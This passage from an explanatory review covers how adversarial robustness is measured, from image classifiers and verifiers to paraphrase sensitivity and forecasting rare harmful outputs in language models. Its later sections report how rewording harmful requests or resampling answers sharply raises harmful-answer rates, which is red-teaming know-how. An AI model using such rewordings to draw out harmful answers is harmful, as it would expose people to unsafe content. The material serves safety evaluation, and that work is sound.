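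Nakkiran objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad, because any robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data and differs only on altered inputs. The definition alone therefore can't show whether a failure reflects the data. The relabelling experiment is better evidence of real patterns in the data, since a network couldn't learn to recognise normal images from a counterpart that differs only on altered inputs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could explain that result too, because attacks activate combinations of useful internal features, but they didn't test this.

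Stevinson and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in image classifiers. When they forced a CIFAR-10 network to represent its ten classes in two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary, and that its importance probably varies between networks.

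Whatever the cause, the score from retrained copies helps a developer choose how to fix a failure. If the score is low, retraining will probably remove that particular failure, though the new network will have failures of its own. If it is high, the failure will probably return after retraining, so the developer has to change the data, the network's design or the training method.

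## What does a count of violations measure?

Developers seldom trace every failure to its cause. They usually report one number for the whole model, such as how many test inputs it gets wrong under attack. For example, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier and ran AutoAttack on it with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The classifier got 73.71% of the 10,000 test images right and failed on the other 2,629.

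The attack did not cause all of those failures. The network was right on 93.68% of the unaltered images, so it got about 632 wrong before they were altered. The attack turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly 2,000 cases.

### When the right answer changes

Bartoldson and colleagues also checked whether the altered images still matched their labels. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the altered versions of all 2,629 images and rated their confidence in each answer as high or low. An image counted as valid if two of the four judges named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images (28%) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the altered image showed a recognisable object of another class. The rest were too ambiguous to identify.

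Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction is rough because the only human judges were three of the researchers. Some of the 727 images may also have been hard to recognise before they were altered. The judges averaged about 64% accuracy on the altered images, and Bartoldson and colleagues report that this was 25% below the judges' accuracy on the originals. The judges must therefore have misread more than a tenth of the originals.

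An invalid image also doesn't show that the model is robust near that data point. AutoAttack searches the ε-ball for any image that the network misclassifies, whether or not people can still recognise the object. The same ball may contain another image that people still see as a horse but the network misclassifies. The remaining 1,902 failures are therefore only those for which AutoAttack found a recognisable image, and the true number of mistakes could be higher.

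The study suggests that 100% accuracy is the wrong target. The three people would have averaged 90.46% if they had also correctly classified every image the network got right. The study's scaling laws, which predict accuracy from the sizes of the network and its training set, level off near the same figure. But 90.46% doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack was aimed at the network.

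A count of flips can also miss errors where the prediction stays the same although the right answer has changed, as Diochnos and colleagues showed with strings of bits. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for such cases among MNIST digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each digit, their program took images of other digits, rotated or shifted them slightly, and picked the one closest to the original. It then changed the original towards that image by as much as ε allowed. One of the researchers also edited images by hand under the same limit. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

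At ε = 0.3, the limit Mądry and colleagues used to train their MNIST network, the program succeeded on 21% of images and the hand edits on 26%. At ε = 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the hand edits on 88%.

Tramèr and colleagues tested these images on a network with a certificate for ε = 0.4. The certificate proves that, for at least 87% of test images, the network predicts the correct label and keeps predicting it under any change within that limit. The network gave the original label for 96% of the program's 100 images, but its predictions matched the people's labels for only 63%. For the hand-edited images, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees that the prediction stays the same even when a change within the limit should alter it.

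Networks with fewer violations did worse on this test. Among the images at ε = 0.3 where people saw a new digit, an ordinary network's label matched theirs on 33%, and the label from Mądry and colleagues' network matched on none.

Suppose the nearest image with a different right answer lies at distance 0.25 from a given digit. At ε = 0.3, a perfect classifier has a violation around that digit, so the ideal count is above zero. A classifier with no violation there must be wrong somewhere in the ball. A smaller ε avoids the problem for this digit but also leaves out larger changes that don't alter what the digit is.

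A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. We could then classify every image with just one labelled example per class, by giving each image the label of its nearest example.

The problem isn't visible in the dataset. Yang and colleagues found that the closest training images with different labels are well over 0.4 apart, but the training set doesn't include the images that people relabelled. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an endless supply of centred and straightened digits might not include them.

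### Which inputs the count covers

By the theorem of Izza and Marques-Silva, a demand for no violations anywhere would rule out every useful model.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Izza and Marques-Silva show how easy such violations are to find. They joined two copies of a network and used a solver to search for any two inputs within ε of each other that the network puts in different classes. They ran 11 tests on five image networks, with ε as low as 0.001. The solver found a pair in all nine tests that finished, twice in under a tenth of a second. The remaining two tests reached the one-hour limit. These results don't distinguish a good network from a bad one, because the theorem guarantees such a pair for both.

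A count of violations is only meaningful for a stated set of inputs. In the five-point example with ε = 0.01, one of the five training points (20%) has a violation. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only the 2% within 0.01 of the point where the model's prediction switches have one. Both figures are correct for the same model and ε. Which one predicts the violation rate when the model is used depends on where future inputs fall.

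The theorem's conclusion need not hold for a model that may decline to answer. If a strip of "don't know" answers wider than ε separates every pair of classes, no two inputs within ε of each other get different classes. The drawback is that the model doesn't classify inputs in the strip.

### Counting regions instead of inputs

One fault can cause many violations. Suppose the admissions model has a faulty threshold at a grade of 8.3. With ε = 0.05, the threshold may cause a violation for every applicant with a grade between 8.25 and 8.35. An auditor might find 3 such applicants in a small sample and 300 in a large one.

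For tree ensembles, Naik and colleagues count regions instead, using a tool called XCount. The regions are the boxes between the trees' thresholds, and the output is constant within each box. The user chooses which features may change, how many thresholds the change may cross and how large a difference in output matters. A box is sensitive if the output of another box within those limits differs by more than the chosen amount.

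The worked example has two trees and two features. The first feature has thresholds at 3 and 4, and the second has thresholds at 2 and 3, which makes nine boxes. A box counts if moving the first feature across one threshold, with the second feature fixed, changes the output by more than 80. Two boxes qualify, both with the second feature below 2. The output is 70 in the box where the first feature is below 3 and −15 in the box where it is between 3 and 4, a difference of 85. The count is two however many test inputs fall in those boxes.

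A single fault can produce several sensitive boxes. In this example, one jump produces two, one on each side. If a third tree split the second feature at 1, with almost no effect on the output, the same jump would produce four. A model with more thresholds can therefore have a higher count for the same behaviour. When Naik and colleagues compared models trained with different amounts of regularisation, they avoided this problem by dividing the input space at the thresholds of all the models together.

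Large ensembles have too many boxes to check one by one. For each permitted pair of settings for the chosen features, XCount works out which boxes are sensitive. It then combines the results by random sampling, without double-counting boxes that appear under several pairs. In the experiments, each estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, XCount finished 1,552 of 3,194 problems, and the next best tool finished 721. The ensembles had at most 100 trees, so the method can't yet handle many models of the size that Chandra and colleagues studied.

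Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. But 1% of the boxes need not contain 1% of the borrowers, because one box may hold half of them while thousands of others hold none.

### Restricting the search to realistic inputs

Boxes that contain no real people matter less to most audits. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, had built a tool to check whether an ensemble is sensitive to chosen features at all. Varshney and colleagues added the two ways of using the training data mentioned earlier, which work as follows:

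- To favour common values, the search scores each feature value by how often it occurs in the training data, multiplies the scores, and looks for the sensitive pair with the highest product.
- To avoid empty regions, a solver first finds boxes, each defined by at most three features, that contain no training data. The search then has to stay out of them.

Scoring features separately can miss unlikely combinations, because two values can each be common yet rarely occur together. This may explain why the search could still return someone listed as both "female" and "husband". Excluding empty regions can catch such combinations, but only if the solver finds the right box among the 1,500 it may use.

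Using both methods together reduced the average distance to real data from 0.57 to 0.17, as reported earlier. Avoiding empty regions alone reduced it to 0.31, and favouring common values alone reduced it to 0.26. The combined search ended closer to the data than the unrestricted search in about 86% of comparisons and farther away in about 12%.

Varshney and colleagues measure the distance to the whole box rather than to the input the solver returns. Suppose a sensitive box covers ages 40 to 50 and the solver returns someone aged 41. A real person aged 49 who matches on everything else is inside the box, so the right distance is zero, even though the two ages differ by eight years.

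Their tool looks for one sensitive pair at a time, while XCount counts every sensitive box, realistic or not. An auditor might want to combine the two by counting only the sensitive boxes that contain real people or lie close to them.

### Flips that nobody found

A count can also be too low. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy under their 40-step PGD attack tends to be about 1 percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. On 10,000 images, a developer who used only PGD would miss about 100 failures that AutoAttack finds, and AutoAttack may miss others.

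Verifiers are limited in a different way, because they often run out of time. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) describes how the annual verification competition handles unresolved cases. If no tool finds a valid counterexample, the organisers treat the network as robust around that input, even if tools timed out. If the tools disagree because of rounding, the organisers go by the majority.

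The convention is understandable because the organisers need some answer to score the tools against, but in a safety report it would count unknown results as safe. Suppose a verifier finds violations around 20 of 100 inputs, proves that 65 have none and times out on the other 15. The true count is between 20 and 35, and reporting only one of those figures would hide the uncertainty.

Troxell and colleagues built test networks for which the right answer is known in advance. In one design, the first layers turn every input in the ball into the same value. For a single number x that can vary between α and β, they compute

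t + max(α − x, 0) + max(x − β, 0).

Both added terms are zero throughout that range, so the result is always t. The rest of the network, however large and complicated, always receives the same value and gives the same answer. Any counterexample a verifier reports must therefore be wrong.

The tests uncovered several numerical tolerance problems and a programming bug in popular verifiers. These networks are robust by design, so they can expose false alarms and timeouts. A tester needs networks with a known violation to catch a verifier that wrongly declares a vulnerable network safe.

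### What an attacker would count

Apart from adding missed flips, the corrections above mostly reduce the count. Someone responsible for security could object that an attacker just needs a flip that benefits them. Like the applicant with 8.49, the attacker doesn't care whether that flip was foreseeable or an anomaly. It also makes no difference to the attacker whether the same fault explains a hundred other flips.

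Attackers also choose their inputs. A box that contains no past applicants is not safe if anyone can enter those values in the form, so a search restricted to realistic inputs may miss the ones an attacker would use. Merging 300 violations into one fault hides the fact that 300 people could exploit it. If a verifier times out, a defender has to allow that an attacker may find a violation the verifier didn't.

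This objection holds for security, where the raw count is often the better starting point. But an attacker can use a flip only if they can make the change and gain from it. An applicant with 8.51, for example, gains nothing from a flip to rejection.

Some flips are correct because the right answer has changed too. If someone redraws a 3 so that everybody reads it as a 5, a model that also classifies it as a 5 is correct. But if an applicant forges a grade, the model's answer is right for the transcript and wrong for the applicant. The raw count also leaves out attacks that work without a flip. If a model still classifies a digit as a 3 when people see a 5, an attacker could use that to hide a real change.

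The raw count is a poor guide for an engineer looking for faults, because it includes correct flips and counts the same fault more than once. When the verifier times out on an input, the engineer has nothing to inspect.

The table shows the difference for 100 violations in an invented audit. A school checks its admissions model, finds violations around 100 applicants, and works out the cause of each one.

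| Cause of the flip (invented data) | Violations | Flips an applicant could exploit | Faults to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The school's real cut-off of 8.5, for applicants just below it | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| The same cut-off, for applicants just above it | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| One faulty threshold for essay length, close to 30 rejected applicants | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Ten unrelated faults, each close to one rejected applicant | 10 | 10 | 10 |
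| Two faulty thresholds for age, which the school checks against official records | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Values that the application form doesn't accept | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **65** | **13** |

The raw count is about one and a half times the number of exploitable flips, but nearly eight times the number of faults. Correcting the essay threshold would remove 30 violations but only one fault. Any change to the model that removed the 25 flips just below the cut-off would break the school's own rule, so the school would have to check transcripts instead. If the verifier had also timed out on five more applicants, the number of exploitable flips could be anywhere from 65 to 70, but the engineer's list would still have 13 entries.

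## Does nearby behaviour predict failures in language models?

For images, every method so far relies on changing an input by a tiny amount. Text doesn't allow this, because there is no sentence halfway between "profits rose" and "profits fell". The neighbours of a text have to be other whole texts, such as paraphrases or copies with a typing error, and someone has to decide which count as close. Counting changed letters doesn't work well, since inserting "not" changes only three letters but reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it.

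Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, use a second model, called an embedding model, as a proxy for closeness in meaning. It turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The neighbourhood of a text contains every text whose list is within a distance η of its own, where η is called the paraphrase budget. But the proxy can be wrong. If it places "profits rose 5%" close to "profits fell 5%", a classifier that correctly separates them is still counted as violating robustness.

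A second complication is that language models usually choose each word at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can get a safe answer once and a harmful one the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely word, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when it answered each request 10,000 times with randomly chosen words. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

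Another language model judged these answers. At this scale, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would label at least one answer "harmful" for 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Because a single answer from models like these is weak evidence, the useful measure is the probability of failure at each prompt.

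### When a paraphrase can flip a classifier

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari study a simpler case, a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same text. Its last layer is a linear read-out, which computes a score from the model's internal features and switches class when the score crosses zero. Let γ be the margin, the distance from the text's features to that boundary. Let √Σ be the largest rate at which paraphrasing can move the features towards the boundary, per unit of distance under the proxy. If both models respond linearly to small changes, a paraphrase within the budget can flip the prediction exactly when

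η · √Σ > γ.

The local spread Σ equals wᵀJB⁻¹Jᵀw, where w is the direction in feature space that points straight to the boundary, J describes how each kind of rewording moves the features, and B describes how far those rewordings are from the original under the proxy. Suppose two kinds of rewording, at right angles under the proxy, move the score by 3 and 8 per unit of proxy distance. Σ is then 3² + 8² = 73, and √Σ is about 8.5. With a margin of 2, a flip becomes possible once η exceeds 2/8.5, or about 0.23.

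This smallest budget, Z = γ/√Σ, resembles the Lipschitz radius, but it is an estimate rather than a guarantee because it uses only the rate of change at the original text. The predicted share of inputs that can be flipped at budget η is the share with Z below η.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the condition on FinBERT, which labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They used 190 sentences that FinBERT classified correctly. Because it is impossible to differentiate with respect to a sentence, they approximated small changes in two ways. The first allowed blends of several words at each position. The second allowed blends of real paraphrases, and a typical sentence had 35 of these.

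In tests with blended words, the linear approximation was accurate up to a budget of about 0.03. Beyond that, the score moved less than predicted. But no real paraphrase came within a budget of about 0.25, so the approximation was reliable only at distances too small to reach one.

At larger budgets, the version based on real paraphrases predicted that 97% of the sentences could be flipped, but trying all the paraphrases flipped only 39%. This share rose with the number of paraphrases tried, from 11% with 4 per sentence to 31% with 25, so some of the other predicted flips may exist among paraphrases that nobody generated.

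Blending the paraphrases probably also inflates the prediction. Suppose 36 paraphrases lie at right angles to each other under the proxy, and each moves the score by 1 per unit of distance. The best blend of them moves it by √36 = 6 per unit, but no sentence corresponds to that blend.

Z was better at ranking sentences. Its detection score was 91% for identifying sentences with a flip within a typical paraphrase distance, where guessing gives 50%. Its rank correlation with the distance to the nearest flip was 0.58 across 184 sentences. Supposedly these include only sentences that flipped, which is hard to reconcile with the 39%. Perhaps most of the flips lay beyond the largest budget in the search, or led to a class other than the runner-up.

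However, this ranking was not a forecast, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari had to run FinBERT on all the paraphrases to compute Z, and doing so already shows which ones flip. The version with blended words avoids this problem, but they did not compare its ranking with real flips. They also did not test whether Z ranks sentences better than the margin alone, which already works well for many adversarially trained image classifiers.

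### The best and worst wording of a request

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured how much the wording of a request matters for models that write answers. They wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a small benchmark and checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same. A second model estimated how likely each answer was to beat GPT-4's. The table shows this win rate with the original wording, and with the worst and best of the 11 wordings for each request.

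| Model | Original wording | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2b | 16.3% | 4.4% | 36.6% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5% | 5.4% | 39.9% |
| Llama-2-7b | 25.6% | 5.4% | 43.5% |
| Llama-2-70b | 32.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% |

The gap grows with the number of wordings tried. For Llama-2-70b, it was 16 percentage points with two wordings and 45 with all 11. Some gap would appear even if wording made no difference, because the scores are noisy and the gap is between the highest and lowest.

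Cao and colleagues then tried to identify the worst wording in advance, but no method worked well. A prompt's predictability to the model correlated positively with performance for some requests and negatively for about as many others. A small network trained on the model's internal state picked the better of two wordings about half the time, no better than guessing. When prompted to choose between the best and worst wordings, Llama-2-70b was right 59% of the time, and the other three models they tested about 50%.

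Other models' results did not help much either. Cao and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure agreement between the models' rankings of the wordings. It was 0.24 for all seven models and 0.55 for the two Gemma models. They interpreted this as stronger agreement within a family, but W depends on the number of models, and two random rankings give 0.5 on average. Both values correspond to an average rank correlation of only about 0.1 between pairs of models.

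Later work suggests that part of the measured sensitivity came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 versions of the instructions around each question. Rigid scoring rules often rejected correct answers because they were in an unexpected format. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the 12 versions was 28 percentage points under such rules, but 0.5 points when a language model judged the answers.

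But stable average accuracy can hide changes on individual questions, because gains and losses cancel out. When people marked a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions were either right in all 12 versions or wrong in all 12. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. Hua and colleagues made the models always choose the most likely word, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes.

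Rewording the questions themselves also changes results. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two 7-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on paraphrased questions, although some paraphrases turned wrong answers into right ones. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how unusual a model's writing is, compared six wordings of one prompt. Across pairs of wordings, the rank correlation between the model rankings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75.

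Predicting the effect of a particular wording remains hard. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a dataset for this task and notes that models can generate variations of a prompt but can't identify which will work best. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes choosing the best paraphrase as challenging.

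Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approached the problem through smoothness. A language model turns a prompt into a hidden state, a list of internal numbers from which it computes the probability of the next word. For two prompts with hidden states h₀ and h₁, the logarithm of that probability changes by at most about

(size of the gradient at h₀) × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

The gradient comes from one point, as with Z, so the approximation can fail when the states are far apart. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which brought images of the same class closer together. The comparison is uneven because they scaled the image features to length 1, which limits distances to 2, but did not scale the hidden states.

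Within each of four families of small models, those with a larger value of this product tended to be more sensitive to wording. In one comparison, typing errors moved the hidden state most, formatting errors moved it less, and paraphrases moved it least. These results help predict which models and kinds of change are risky, but not which wording will fail.

A model's behaviour on one prompt can also be a poor predictor of its behaviour on a paraphrase. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful answer for 309 requests and 25 ordinary rewordings of each. Rewording a request often changed this probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording.

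### Forecasting the worst of many queries

It may still be possible to predict how severe the worst failure will be without knowing which prompt will cause it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from a small sample of queries. They call the probability that a query produces a given unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and proceed as follows:

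1. Measure p for each query in the sample.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n should reach, and convert that back to a probability.

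Suppose the line gives a score of −2 for the riskiest query in 100 and −1.5 for the riskiest in 1,000. Extending the line gives −1 for the riskiest in 10,000 and −0.5 for the riskiest in 100,000. These four scores correspond to probabilities of 0.06%, 1.1%, 6.6% and 19%.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which CLEVER also uses. CLEVER extrapolates from points around one input, whereas this method extrapolates across different queries. It therefore predicts the highest probability in a large batch, or how many queries will exceed a threshold, but can't identify which queries those will be.

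Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and the base models behind them. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

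Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a threshold were better, typically off by a factor of six or seven. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

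Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer, and used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but this was an easier test because the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups.

The method works only if the line stays straight beyond the sample and the sample includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a particularly risky kind. A sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing one, so the line would probably describe only the safer queries, while 100,000 later queries would contain about ten risky ones.

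In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found such underestimates with real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In an example chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast Qwen3-0.6B's highest probability on 2,050 others, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

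Their analysis also explains why the method tends to overestimate when its assumptions hold. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 queries as a one-in-1,001 case, but that query is on average rarer than this on a logarithmic scale, so the line rises too steeply.

If common queries contain little information about the rare ones, a better formula can't make the forecasts accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tuned the models themselves to make the forecasts more accurate. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 for language models told to keep a password secret, and 14 for an agent avoiding traps in a simple game. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a median factor of 3.3.
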